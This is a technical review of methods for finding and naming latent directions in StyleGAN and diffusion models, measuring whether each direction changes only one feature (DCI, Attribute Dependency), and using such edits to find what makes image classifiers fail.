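Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, call their hyperplane method InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces and used a network trained on labelled celebrity photographs to score them for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each feature, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fitted a linear classifier to the latent codes of 70% of these faces. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane,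 the equivalent of a flat plane in 512 dimensions. The unit vector *n* perpendicular to it is the feature's direction.

On an older GAN without a mapping network, these boundaries correctly classified more than 95% of clear-cut faces that had played no part in the fitting. On all the remaining random faces, accuracy was between 75% and 90%, depending on the feature. The directions also overlapped. Age and gender had a dot product of 0.49, so moving a face one unit along the age direction also moved it 0.49 units towards male. To remove the overlap, Shen and colleagues replace the age direction *n*₁ with

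*n*₁ − (*n*₁·*n*₂)*n*₂,

where *n*₂ is the gender direction. The dot product of the new direction with *n*₂ is *n*₁·*n*₂ − *n*₁·*n*₂ = 0.

This correction covers only features the engineer labeled, and it did not work in StyleGAN's W space. The age direction there was already nearly perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet moving along it still added eyeglasses. Perpendicular directions in a latent space can evidently change the same image feature.

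The hyperplane method can also find a direction for image quality. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a boundary, and repaired some faces by moving their latent codes across it. A tester could do the same with failing images to see whether the failures disappear along with the visible flaws.

Wu and colleagues need far fewer labels because they look for single style channels. Suppose an engineer wants the channel for grey hair and has 20 images of grey-haired people. For each example *e*, the method calculates how far every style value is from its average over randomly generated images:

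δᵉ = (*s*ᵉ − μᵖ)/σᵖ,

where μᵖ and σᵖ are the mean and standard deviation over the random images. It then takes the mean μᵤᵉ and standard deviation σᵤᵉ of these differences over the examples, for each channel *u*, and ranks the channels by

θᵤ = |μᵤᵉ|/σᵤᵉ.

A channel scores highly if the examples all have unusual values in the same direction. If a channel averages 2 standard deviations above normal among the grey-haired people and varies by 0.5, its score is 4. If it varied by 2 instead, its score would be 1.

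Wu and colleagues first tried this with 1,000 examples for each of 26 facial features, checking the 30 highest-ranked channels by eye. For 16 features, they found a channel that controlled the feature on its own, and for 14 of those it ranked first. They found none for the other ten, which included "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". They then tested smaller sets of examples for sideburns, smiling and grey hair. With 20 examples, the five highest-ranked channels included a verified one more than 92% of the time when the search was limited to channels active in the relevant part of the face.

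The results depend heavily on the choice of examples. If most of the grey-haired people also wear glasses, a channel for glasses may rank highly, so someone still has to check the edits. The method also works poorly for a feature such as age, which combines grey hair, wrinkles and other changes. But a tester may prefer separate channels, because a failure caused by wrinkles calls for different training data from one caused by grey hair.

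### Directions that someone names afterwards

All of these methods require the engineer to know which feature to look for. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) instead draws many random codes, converts them to W, and finds the principal components of the results. A person then moves a slider for each component and names what changes.

The largest components often mix features. In a face model, the second component rotated the head and also changed gender. Applying it to only the first three layers gave a fairly pure rotation, which is consistent with what coarse layers control. Later components could be quite specific. The eleventh changed hair colour when Härkönen and colleagues applied it to only two of the middle layers. Large changes in viewpoint and shape occurred only in roughly the first 20 components, so an engineer looking for pose can skip the later ones.

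*Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) also found GANSpace's directions highly entangled, and got better ones by replacing principal component analysis with independent component analysis. The rotation problem described for VAEs suggests why. Principal components are uncorrelated, but so were the rotated axes for thickness and slant, so uncorrelated axes do not necessarily match individual features. Independent component analysis can find the right axes if the features are not normally distributed, and Härkönen and colleagues had observed that StyleGAN2's components are not normally distributed.

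Some attributes change together because of the training photographs, and limiting an edit to certain layers did not separate them. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while family cars appeared in woods or city streets. Rotating a dog's head often opened its mouth.

The generator also failed to make some edits on certain faces. An edit that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on children, and the lipstick edit had little or no effect on male faces. If a tester applied the wrinkles edit to children and the tested model's output didn't change, the tester might conclude that the model is robust to wrinkles, even though the images contained none.

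Naming thousands of channels by hand is slow. Chen and colleagues' StyleGAN-based test generator uses a vision-language model for this, which takes images and text as input and answers in words. The model compares an image before and after an edit and describes the difference.

A direction's name should be one that other people would also choose. *Explaining in Style* (2021) tested this by showing participants four animations of the same style channel changing and asking them to describe the most prominent change in one to four words. All participants used the word "glasses" for the channel with the most influence on a classifier of perceived age. The descriptions had a word in common for all but one of the channels selected by the study's own method, but for fewer than half of those from Wu and colleagues' ranking.

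An engineer could run a similar check on a vision-language model by asking it to name the same channel from several separate sets of images. The names could agree and still be incomplete. If longer hair always comes with earrings, the model may mention only the hair every time.

### Directions from text and from image analysis

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, converts images and text into vectors that point in similar directions when their content matches. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses CLIP to turn a description into a direction in S. For grey hair, the engineer writes a target such as "a face with grey hair" and a neutral counterpart such as "a face". StyleCLIP puts each phrase into a bank of sentence templates, averages the CLIP vectors for each phrase, and normalises the difference between the two averages to get Δ*t*.

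It then measures the effect of each style channel *c* by generating 100 pairs of images with the channel moved five standard deviations up and down, and recording the change in the image's CLIP vector, Δ*i*꜀. The channel's relevance is the average of Δ*i*꜀ · Δ*t*. The final direction moves each channel in proportion to its relevance and ignores channels whose relevance is below a threshold β. At a high threshold, Patashnik and colleagues' grey hair direction changed only hair colour, but as they lowered the threshold, wrinkles and face shape changed too.

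The channel measurements take about four hours on one graphics card, after which a new description takes almost no extra time. StyleCLIP has two other methods, which adapt the edit to each image. One optimises each image separately, which takes 98 seconds per image, and the other trains a network for each description, which takes 10 to 12 hours. They suit complex targets such as the face of a particular celebrity. A fixed direction in S is more useful for testing because it makes the same change to every code and is less entangled. In one comparison, the fixed direction removed wrinkles and left most other features alone, while the trained network failed to remove the wrinkles.

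A direction found from a text prompt is named after the prompt, so its name describes the change the engineer requested, which may differ from the change it makes to the image. Patashnik and colleagues warn that the edit may not match the description if CLIP was trained on few relevant images or if the generator cannot produce the result. Their method turned tigers into lions easily but had less success turning them into wolves.

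Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, get more exact names from models that outline parts of a face or locate points on it. To find a direction for the mouth, they use a matrix *J* of pixel changes like the one in entropy-ordered flows, but only for the pixels of the mouth. A small step *a* along a unit direction *n* then changes the mouth by about

*a*²*n*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jn*,

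measured as the sum of squared pixel changes. They look for directions that make this quantity large and the same quantity for the rest of the image close to zero. Replacing pixels with the positions of facial landmarks gives directions for shape.

Li and colleagues' direction for the outline of the face also opened the mouth and altered skin colour. They could prevent both side effects, but the outline then changed less for a step of the same size. Raising StyleCLIP's threshold similarly reduces side effects but weakens the intended change. If a cleaner edit has no effect on the tested model, the tester should check that the named feature changed by as much as it did in the original edit.

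### When the generator lacks the detail that matters

Even if every direction is named correctly, the names cover only features the generator can produce. Standard GAN training does not use the tested model, so the generator may lack features that model depends on. For example, a classifier might diagnose a disease from a few small spots on a leaf, while the generator produces convincing leaves without the spots. No direction in the latent space would then show that the classifier depends on them.

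StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style*, deals with this by including the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder *E* converts a training image *x* into a code, and the classifier's output *C*(*x*) is added to it. The generator rebuilds the image from both, giving *x*′ = *G*(*E*(*x*), *C*(*x*)). Besides the usual GAN loss and a penalty for poor reconstruction, training minimises

KL(*C*(*x*′) ‖ *C*(*x*)),

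the divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the rebuilt image and for the original. Suppose the classifier gives a spotted leaf a 90% chance of being sick, and the rebuilt leaf, without its spots, only 10%. The pixels have hardly changed, but the loss is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. The generator can reduce it by drawing the spots.

The researchers compared StylEx with a version trained without the classifier. For each, a search called AttFind picked the ten style channels that most influenced the classifier. The table shows the share of 1,000 images whose classification the researchers could change by editing up to ten channels.

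| Classifier | Standard training | Training with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

An ordinary generator was nearly as good for faces but useless for retinal photographs, because the classifier labeled every generated image as healthy. A tester can check for this problem with little compute by running the tested model on a few thousand generated images and comparing its outputs with those for real images.

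Including the classifier also carries a risk, because the generator could reduce the KL loss by adding faint patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a person. Participants' descriptions of the face and pet channels mostly agreed, which is evidence against this for those images. In a separate matching task, they also recognised the leaf channels 92% of the time. Neither task included retinal images, though the paper reports that the main retinal channels match known signs of disease.

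The other drawback is computing time, since every tested model needs its own generator. Training StyleGAN2 at full resolution took nine days on eight graphics cards for faces and thirteen days for cars. Training on smaller images is faster, but a team that retrains its classifier every week could hardly train a new generator each time. It could reuse the old generator, but that may lack details that only the new classifier relies on.

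*Linking in Style*, by Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, connects a classifier to a StyleGAN with less computation. They use a pretrained StyleGAN-XL, which can generate every class in the large ImageNet photograph collection, to make 5,000 images of each class they study. They run the classifier on these images and fit a linear regression from the activations in its second-to-last layer to the codes in W. An engineer can then change one unit's activation, convert the result to a code and generate an image to see what the unit represents. To name the change, Wehrheim and colleagues outline parts such as ears and legs in each image and measure how their size, brightness and shape differ.

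Fitting this link to another classifier is quick, but the generator stays the same, so it still cannot produce any detail it could not produce before. The method also does not yet work for vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, or for real photographs.

### Editing real photographs

To edit a photograph, an engineer first has to find a latent code that reproduces it, a step called inversion. The usual approach starts from an average code and adjusts it until the generated image resembles the photograph. With StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues could almost perfectly recover images that the generator had made, but their reconstructions of real photographs differed visibly from the originals. Shen and colleagues found that inversion with the older GAN tended to turn East Asian faces into Western ones, a more serious failure.

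Wu and colleagues found that searching a larger space reconstructed images more accurately, with S the most accurate, followed by W+ and then W. After editing, however, images from W looked the most natural, followed by W+ and then S. The generator normally computes the 9,088 style values in S from only 512 numbers, so most combinations of style values never occur in training. A search that can set every value freely may reproduce the photograph with one of these combinations, and changing a channel can then distort the image.

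They compromised by training an encoder to predict style values from a photograph, then refining the prediction with 50 steps of optimisation instead of a few thousand. The encoder starts the search near codes that the generator handles well, and the short search stays close to them.

As with blurry VAE images, a tester should compare the edited image with the reconstruction, not the photograph. The tested model should also give about the same output for the reconstruction as for the photograph. If it does not, inversion has changed something the model relies on, and the tester should discard that photograph. Starting from generated images avoids inversion, but someone then has to label them correctly.

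### Single-feature edits with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, have largely replaced GANs for general image generation. They can generate far more kinds of scene than a StyleGAN trained on faces or cars. Some, such as FLUX.1 Kontext (Black Forest Labs, 2025), can also edit a photograph from a written instruction like "make the hair grey", so the tester needs no special generator or separate inversion. But such an instruction does not specify how grey the hair should become, and the model may also alter other parts of the photograph.

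*SliderSpace* (2025) gives diffusion models something like latent directions. It generates many images from one prompt, finds the principal components of their CLIP vectors, and trains a small add-on to the diffusion model for each component. An engineer can turn each add-on up or down but, as with GANSpace, has to name it afterwards.

*LeapFactual* uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to alter an image until the classifier's prediction changes. The alteration can involve several features at once, so it doesn't isolate the cause of the change. StyleGANs still have a practical advantage for narrow subjects such as faces, because the tester can move one known channel by a known amount and repeat the same edit on thousands of images.

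## Measuring whether a direction changes only one feature

A direction named "grey hair" may also add wrinkles, and a tester who misses the wrinkles will report the wrong cause of a failure. Researchers check for such side effects either by measuring how well each latent dimension predicts each feature across many images, or by editing images along a direction and measuring what changes. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that the right axes cannot be identified from images alone, so both methods need labels from people or from annotator models (classifiers, CLIP or vision-language models).

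### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams turned their definitions of disentanglement and completeness into scores, which they report together with a third, informativeness. The three go by the name DCI. To calculate them for *K* features, a researcher trains *K* regressors, each of which predicts one feature from the whole latent code, and records how heavily each regressor relies on each dimension. Let *R*ᵢⱼ be the importance of dimension *i* for predicting feature *j*. Then

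*P*ᵢⱼ = *R*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *R*ᵢₖ

is the share of dimension *i*'s importance that goes to feature *j*, and the disentanglement of the dimension is

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log *P*ᵢⱼ,

with logarithms to base *K*. The score is 1 if all the importance goes to one feature and 0 if it is equal for all *K*. The overall score is the average Σρᵢ*D*ᵢ, where the weight ρᵢ is dimension *i*'s share of all the importance, so unused dimensions hardly count.

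Completeness applies the same formula to a feature instead of a dimension. It is 1 if only one dimension contributes to predicting the feature, and 0 if every dimension contributes equally. Informativeness is how accurately the regressors predict the features. *DCI-ES* (2022) extends these metrics with a score for explicitness, which is high when even a simple regressor can predict the features well.

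Suppose there are two features, and a dimension has 90% of its importance on stroke thickness and 10% on height. Its disentanglement is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1 − 0.14 − 0.33 = 0.53.

If the researcher adds 29 more features and the dimension predicts none of them, its score rises to 0.91 because the logarithms are now to base 31, even though the dimension is as entangled as before. A more stable figure is *K*¹⁻ᴰ, the number of equally important features that would give the same score. It is 1.4 in both cases.

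*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) raises a more serious objection. When a dimension follows one feature well but is weakly related to all the others, the many small shares of importance lower its score. With 31 features, a dimension with 80% of its importance on grey hair and the rest spread evenly over the other 30 scores 0.66. A dimension split equally between grey hair and wrinkles scores 0.80, although it cannot show which of the two makes a model fail. A tester therefore needs the individual shares for each dimension as well as the score.

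### How StyleGAN2's latent spaces score

Wu and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to calculate these scores for a GAN trained on real photographs. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes in Z, recorded the corresponding codes in W and S, and ran 40 classifiers on every face, one for each attribute labeled in CelebA. They kept the 31 attributes that were present in between 5% and 95% of the faces. For each attribute, they used only the 10,000 faces (2%) with the highest classifier scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, half for training the regressors and half for testing them.

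A second experiment compared S with W+. Giving each of the 18 layers its own random code made the faces look less natural, and only 25 attributes were still common enough to use.

| Space | Attributes | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | Effective attributes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 10.7 |
| W | 31 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 4.9 |
| S | 31 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 2.4 |
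| W+ | 25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 4.4 |
| S, second experiment | 25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 3.3 |

The last column is an approximate calculation that does not appear in the study. It applies *K*¹⁻ᴰ to the overall score, so for S it is 31⁰·²⁵, or about 2.4. The overall score is a weighted average of the *D*ᵢ, so the result is a weighted geometric mean of the per-channel figures, which is lower than their weighted arithmetic mean unless all the figures are equal. If half of the importance came from channels that each follow one attribute, and the other half from channels that each follow about 5.6 attributes, S would still score 0.75. The score therefore supports choosing S over W, but it cannot show that a particular channel follows only one attribute.

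A tester also cannot compare scores between studies. The score for S fell from 0.75 to 0.63 in the second experiment, although the generator was the same. *Semantic Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (Shukor, Yao and colleagues, 2022) measured W+ with 2,000 real faces and 40 attributes and reported a disentanglement of 0.67 and a completeness of 0.53, compared with Wu and colleagues' 0.54 and 0.64. Scores also depend on the type of regressor. Eastwood and Williams scored the same VAE, trained on images of a teapot, at 0.67 with a linear method and at 0.86 with random forests, which average many decision trees.

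Edits can have obvious side effects even when the disentanglement score is fairly good. When Shukor and colleagues edited faces in W+, adding makeup and lipstick to a man turned him into a woman, and changing a face's gender to male also added a beard. They then trained an invertible network to convert W+ into a space where labelled attributes are easier to separate. The score rose only from 0.67 in W+ to 0.73 in the new space, but the edits they show there have visibly fewer side effects.

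### Limits of the StyleSpace measurements

For each attribute, Wu and colleagues left the 96% of faces between the two extremes out of the regressors' data. Using clear cases reduces classifier errors, but a tester usually makes moderate edits to ordinary faces, where an attribute is partly present or hard to judge. The DCI experiment was also limited to faces.

For other subjects, the available evidence is about where in the image a channel acts. Wu and colleagues divided 1,000 generated images into regions such as hair and mouth, calculated which pixels each channel affected most, and called a channel locally active if it mainly affected the same region in most images. The share of locally active channels was 30.9% for faces, 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. Part of the difference may come from the models that outlined the regions, but a car or bedroom generator probably offers fewer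 precise controls than a face generator.

A channel can also act in one region without having an effect there that people can name. Wu and colleagues judged 62 of 90 channels to be meaningful when they took the ten most localised in each of nine regions of the face, and 103 of 180 when they took the 20 most localised. They call these counts subjective, and some of the channels may control the same feature, such as lip size.

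The researchers also judged by eye whether a channel controlled a named attribute. Ten of the 26 attributes, including "young" and "chubby", had no single controlling channel, which the researchers attribute to correlations in the training photographs. High cheekbones go with smiling, for example, and big lips with skin colour. Some failures were due to the search method, which found no channel for arched or bushy eyebrows. The researchers found both by looking through the channels that act on the eyebrow region. However, the 16 successes include an earrings channel that the researchers mark in their table as entangled with gender.

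### Predicting a feature and controlling it

A more basic weakness of DCI for testing is that its regressors find the dimensions that predict a feature, which may not control it. If grey-haired people in the generated faces tend to wear glasses, the glasses channel will help to predict grey hair, even if raising that channel doesn't change the hair.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used language models to test how much the properties a dimension predicts can differ from those it controls. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and studied sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's internal activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The disentanglement scores were high, meaning that most dimensions predicted only one property of a sentence. They then increased the value of the dimension that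 correlated best with each property and measured how the other properties changed.

For each edit, the researchers divided the change in the intended property by the sum of the changes in all the unrelated ones. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Since the sum covers several properties, the ratio can be below 1 even when each side effect is smaller than the intended change. But the dimensions were much less selective than the researchers had expected from their DCI scores. The effect of raising two dimensions at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between dimensions do not explain the side effects.

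Testers have no reason to assume that an image generator behaves differently from a language model, though it may. DCI is useful for choosing a latent space to search, but testers need to measure actual edits before accepting a particular direction.

### Attribute Dependency

Wu and colleagues proposed such a measurement, called Attribute Dependency (AD). It uses each attribute classifier's logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. Logits work better here than probabilities, which level off. A lipstick classifier may give a probability near 1 for both light and heavy lipstick, while its logits still differ.

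Suppose an edit is meant to change attribute *t*, and let Δ*l*ᵢ be the change it causes in the logit of another attribute *i*. Dividing by σ(*l*ᵢ), the standard deviation of that logit over a large set of generated images, puts all the attributes on the same scale. With *k* other attributes,

mean-AD = average over images of (1/*k*) Σ |Δ*l*ᵢ|/σ(*l*ᵢ),

max-AD = average over images of the largest |Δ*l*ᵢ|/σ(*l*ᵢ).

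The published formulas omit the absolute value signs, but a tester should include them, because without them an increase in one attribute would cancel a decrease in another.

Max-AD is often more informative than mean-AD for attribution. If a grey hair edit changes wrinkles by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves 29 other attributes unchanged, max-AD is 1.5 but mean-AD is only 1.5/30, or 0.05. The low mean makes the edit look very clean, even though the wrinkles could be what makes the tested model fail.

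Wu and colleagues compared their single channels with directions from GANSpace, which uses principal components, and InterFaceGAN, which uses separating hyperplanes. For a fair comparison, they used the same 3,000 images for every method and adjusted the edit strengths so that each method changed the target's logit by the same amount, from a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one. They also included a control group of images regenerated from the same latent code with different random noise. This noise changes only small details of hair, skin and background, so any change in the control group's logits is mostly classifier noise.

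The single channels had lower mean-AD and max-AD than both other methods for all three attributes compared (gender, grey hair and lipstick). They also changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face recognition network. In the example images, which use a stronger edit, InterFaceGAN's grey hair direction added wrinkles and GANSpace's aged the rest of the face. The comparison covers only attributes for which all three methods had a direction, and Wu and colleagues had already found good single channels for these. The result might well be different for "young", for which they found no such channel.

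They also excluded images on which a method could not reach the required change. That is reasonable when comparing side effects at equal strength, but it hides how often a direction fails, which a tester needs to know. For example, a wrinkle direction that has no effect on children would look fine if the images of children were excluded.

AD can only detect changes in attributes on its list. Wu and colleagues left out nine attributes that were too rare in the generated faces, including necklaces, moustaches and pale skin, so an edit that gave every woman a necklace could still have a low AD.

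### When the annotator shares the generator's biases

Annotator models can also misjudge the attributes on the list. Wu and colleagues noticed that their lipstick classifier might not recognise lipstick on a man, and their grey hair classifier might miss grey hair on a woman. Both had learned from photographs in which the attribute mostly appears on one gender. Wu and colleagues therefore used only the change in a logit, which followed the visible change better, and ignored whether the logit indicated that the attribute was present.

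Attribute classifiers can still misjudge whether a direction changes only one feature. If a lipstick classifier treats a feminine face as evidence of lipstick, its logit may rise even when a gender edit adds no lipstick. A tester would then reject a direction that changes only gender. A tester could also accept a direction that changes two features. If glasses usually accompany grey hair in the training photographs of both the generator and the classifier, an edit for grey hair may also add glasses, while the classifier attributes part of that change to the hair.

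The risk is greatest when the same model both finds a direction and checks it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, present ZOOM, a test generator that searches for StyleGAN edits that change a classifier's answer. They had ZOOM edit one attribute at a time in 1,000 images and used CLIP to score how much every attribute changed. In the resulting confusion matrix, each column is an edited attribute and each row is a measured one. The largest values lie mostly on the diagonal, where the edited and measured attributes are the same, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the attributes are reasonably disentangled.

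However, CLIP also defined the directions, since ZOOM takes them from StyleCLIP. ZOOM also uses CLIP during its search to keep unchanged the attribute that the tested classifier is supposed to recognise. A channel enters the "bangs" direction because it moves images towards what CLIP represents as bangs, so a high CLIP score for bangs afterwards is almost guaranteed. If CLIP's representation of bangs includes a younger face, part of that score could come from the face.

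The small off-diagonal values are better evidence, because ZOOM does not select its directions to keep every other score constant. This evidence still depends on CLIP detecting the side effects and on someone having listed them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume CLIP is unbiased.

They also ran a study in which 34 people judged whether images looked real and whether an edited image still belonged to the same class as the original, such as cat or dog. Participants agreed that the class was unchanged in 88% to 94% of cases. The study had no question about what else had changed, so it did not test for side effects.

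Comparing ZOOM with AttGAN, a GAN trained with labels for 15 attributes, gives a more independent check. Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier to depend on bangs, then tested it with edits from ZOOM and from AttGAN. Bangs were the most influential attribute in both tests. The classifier appeared more sensitive to the other attributes with ZOOM than with AttGAN, and the researchers think this is probably because AttGAN separates attributes better. If so, some of the sensitivity measured with ZOOM came from side effects of its edits.

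Wu and colleagues' measurements have a milder form of the same problem, because the classifiers that scored AD had also picked the example images used to find the channels. It is unclear whether this overlap favoured their own method, since they also checked the channels by eye and InterFaceGAN depends on attribute classifiers too.

### Side effects in diffusion models

In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a diffusion model reconstructs the image from it. They trained the same small model on 3D Shapes 25 times, each with a different random seed. The runs reconstructed the images about equally well but differed substantially in how well they separated the factors, much as VAE runs do.

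For a larger design, DCI disentanglement averaged 0.83 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The mutual information gap for the same models averaged only 0.22. The gap is low when several dimensions encode the same factor, even if they encode no other factor, and DCI disentanglement alone does not measure such sharing. Rasal and colleagues raised average disentanglement to 0.93 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.04 by weakening the connections that let the diffusion model bypass the code and changing the noise levels used early in training.

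*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measures edits instead. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations inside a diffusion model and matches the autoencoder's dimensions to named attributes. It scores edits by the Editing Precision Ratio, which is the average change in the target attribute's logit divided by the average change in the other attributes' logits. A ratio of 1 means the target attribute changed only as much as the other attributes did on average. The table compares editing a single CASL dimension with five other editing methods, on 32 celebrity photographs per attribute.

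| Target | No edit, reconstruction only | Lowest of the other methods | Highest of the other methods | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 0.95 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Young | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

Smiling is fairly easy to change on its own, but even the best edit for a big nose changed other attributes, on average, almost as much as the nose. CASL's lead is uncertain for most attributes because the results vary widely from image to image; its ratio for blond hair, for example, has a standard deviation of 1.21. Unlike AD, the ratio does not adjust for the different spreads of the logits, so an attribute whose classifier produces large logits can dominate the average.

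The first column of figures shows that converting a photograph to the model's internal form and back changed the attribute scores even without any edits, so a control group is necessary. The ratio score does not show how large those changes were, so a tester should also report its numerator and denominator.

He and colleagues also found that information about smiling is spread over many dimensions. A classifier that used only the best-matched dimension recognised smiling with 67% accuracy, while one that used the best 16 reached 99%. But editing more dimensions at once lowered the precision ratio, so a tester may have to choose between changing part of a feature cleanly and changing more of it with side effects.

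Text prompts are another possible source of entanglement. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of 1,000 objects. At several stages of image generation, they trained linear regressions to predict how people had rated the objects on 229 attributes, such as whether they are dangerous or lightweight. They called two attributes entangled if their regressions had significantly similar or opposite weights. In CLIP's text encoder, 3.7% of attribute pairs were entangled although people's ratings of them were unrelated, compared with 20.2% in the latent code from which the generator produces the image. Two attributes that are separate in CLIP may therefore be harder to separate in the image. However, these are correlations across objects, and the researchers did not edit any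 images.

Some recent work uses "disentanglement" for a weaker property. *Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Semantic-Disentangled VAE* (Page, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a linear classifier can read attributes from the latent code of the VAE that a diffusion model works in. On CelebA, four VAEs had F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Higher scores went with better generated images, which were the researchers' main interest. But a tester cannot infer from such a score that moving along one dimension will change only one feature, because a linear classifier can combine all the dimensions. If thickness and slant have a dimension each, rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the classifier's accuracy the same, but moving along either new axis changes both features.

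### A protocol for accepting or rejecting a direction

The studies above compare methods and latent spaces but do not set a limit beyond which a tester should reject a direction. The limits suggested here are judgements.

The tester first lists the features to monitor. The list should include anything that could change the correct answer, anything the tested model might rely on, and anything that often accompanies the target feature in the generator's training images. For faces, almost every list should include makeup. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) shows an existing editing method that, when asked to give a man bangs, also added traces of makeup and altered his identity. Looking through some edited pairs before finalizing the list helps the tester include unexpected changes, such as the earrings in Balakrishnan and colleagues'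 gender edits.

Each feature then needs a measure that was not used to find the direction. If the direction came from CLIP, classifiers trained on separate labels should check it. Direct measurements are better where they exist, such as stroke thickness measured by the Morpho-MNIST program. For facial expressions, *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how far points on the face move as the edit gets stronger, which requires no attribute classifier. The same points could reveal an unwanted change in face shape.

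The tester can reasonably start with Wu and colleagues' steps of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 standard deviation of the target, plus an unedited control group. The tester should also measure side effects at the edit strength that makes the tested model fail. If failures begin at 3 standard deviations, finding no side effects at 1 is weak evidence that there are none at 3, since strong edits can produce unrealistic images on which the classifiers become unreliable. The tester should count the images on which the edit does not reach its target instead of discarding them.

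People should then describe every difference they see within each pair in a random sample, without knowing the direction's name. If they find no side effect in 100 pairs, the true rate is probably below 3%, because a rate of 3% would produce at least one case in 100 pairs about 95% of the time. With 30 pairs, the limit is about 10%.

A random sample is not enough, however, because a rare side effect can still explain most of the failures. For example, an edit to 1,000 faces might make the tested model fail on 50 of them and add glasses to 40. The added glasses would appear in only 4% of the pairs, but all 40 of those pairs could be among the 50 failures. People should therefore inspect the failing pairs separately, and all of them if there are only a few dozen.

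As a working limit, a tester could reject a direction if any other monitored feature changes by more than a quarter as much as the target. Both changes are measured in standard deviations, after subtracting the average change in the control group. If effects are roughly proportional to the size of the change, a feature at this limit would have to influence the tested model four times as strongly as the target to have an equal effect. The limit should be stricter for a feature that can change the correct answer, because even a small change might make the original label wrong.

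If a direction changes more than one feature, the tester can try a neighbouring channel, restrict the edit to fewer layers or raise StyleCLIP's threshold, and then measure again. If the side effect persists, the tester can still use the direction to produce useful test images under a more accurate name, such as "grey hair with wrinkles", as long as they do not attribute failures to the hair alone.

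## Ranking features by their effect on the tested model

A StyleGAN2 that generates full-size faces has 9,088 style channels, and even a list of carefully checked directions may contain dozens. The engineer has to find out which ones make the tested model fail. They can calculate how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each channel, change each channel by a fixed amount and rerun the model, or start from features that someone has already named.

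### Ranking channels by gradient

Le Coz and colleagues take the gradient approach. They need the tested model's weights and a StyleGAN2 trained on the same kind of image. Their generator receives a class along with the random code, so each generated digit comes with an intended label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random codes for known classes and convert them to style codes *s*.
2. Generate each image *G*(*s*) and run the tested model on it.
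3. Calculate ∂*C*ᵢ(*G*(*s*))/∂*s*ⱼ, where *C*ᵢ is the model's score for the true class *i* and *s*ⱼ is the value of channel *j*. One backward pass through both networks gives this gradient for every channel.
4. Average the gradients over all the codes, or over the codes of one class, and rank the channels by the size of the average. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering the channel reduces the score.

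They tried this on MNIST digits, leaving half clean and adding blur and then noise to the rest. A simple classifier trained on the mixture reached 97% test accuracy. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. The generator's FID was 1.63, so its digits were very close to the training data.

The researchers then varied each of the ten highest-ranked channels and looked at the resulting images. Three channels added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it, and one made it fainter. They had not added deformations or occlusions to the data, so the ranking included corruptions they did not already know about. None of the ten looked like blur. The researchers named these effects by looking at edits to one starting image, and they did not measure side effects.

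Le Coz and colleagues look for the smallest change that causes a failure. They start from the average style code of a class and move one channel until the model's probability for that class falls to 0.50. The resulting images were noisy or deformed for the digit 4. Images of the digit 3 had become more like an 8, a 1 or a 5, so a model that classifies such an image as an 8 may be correct.

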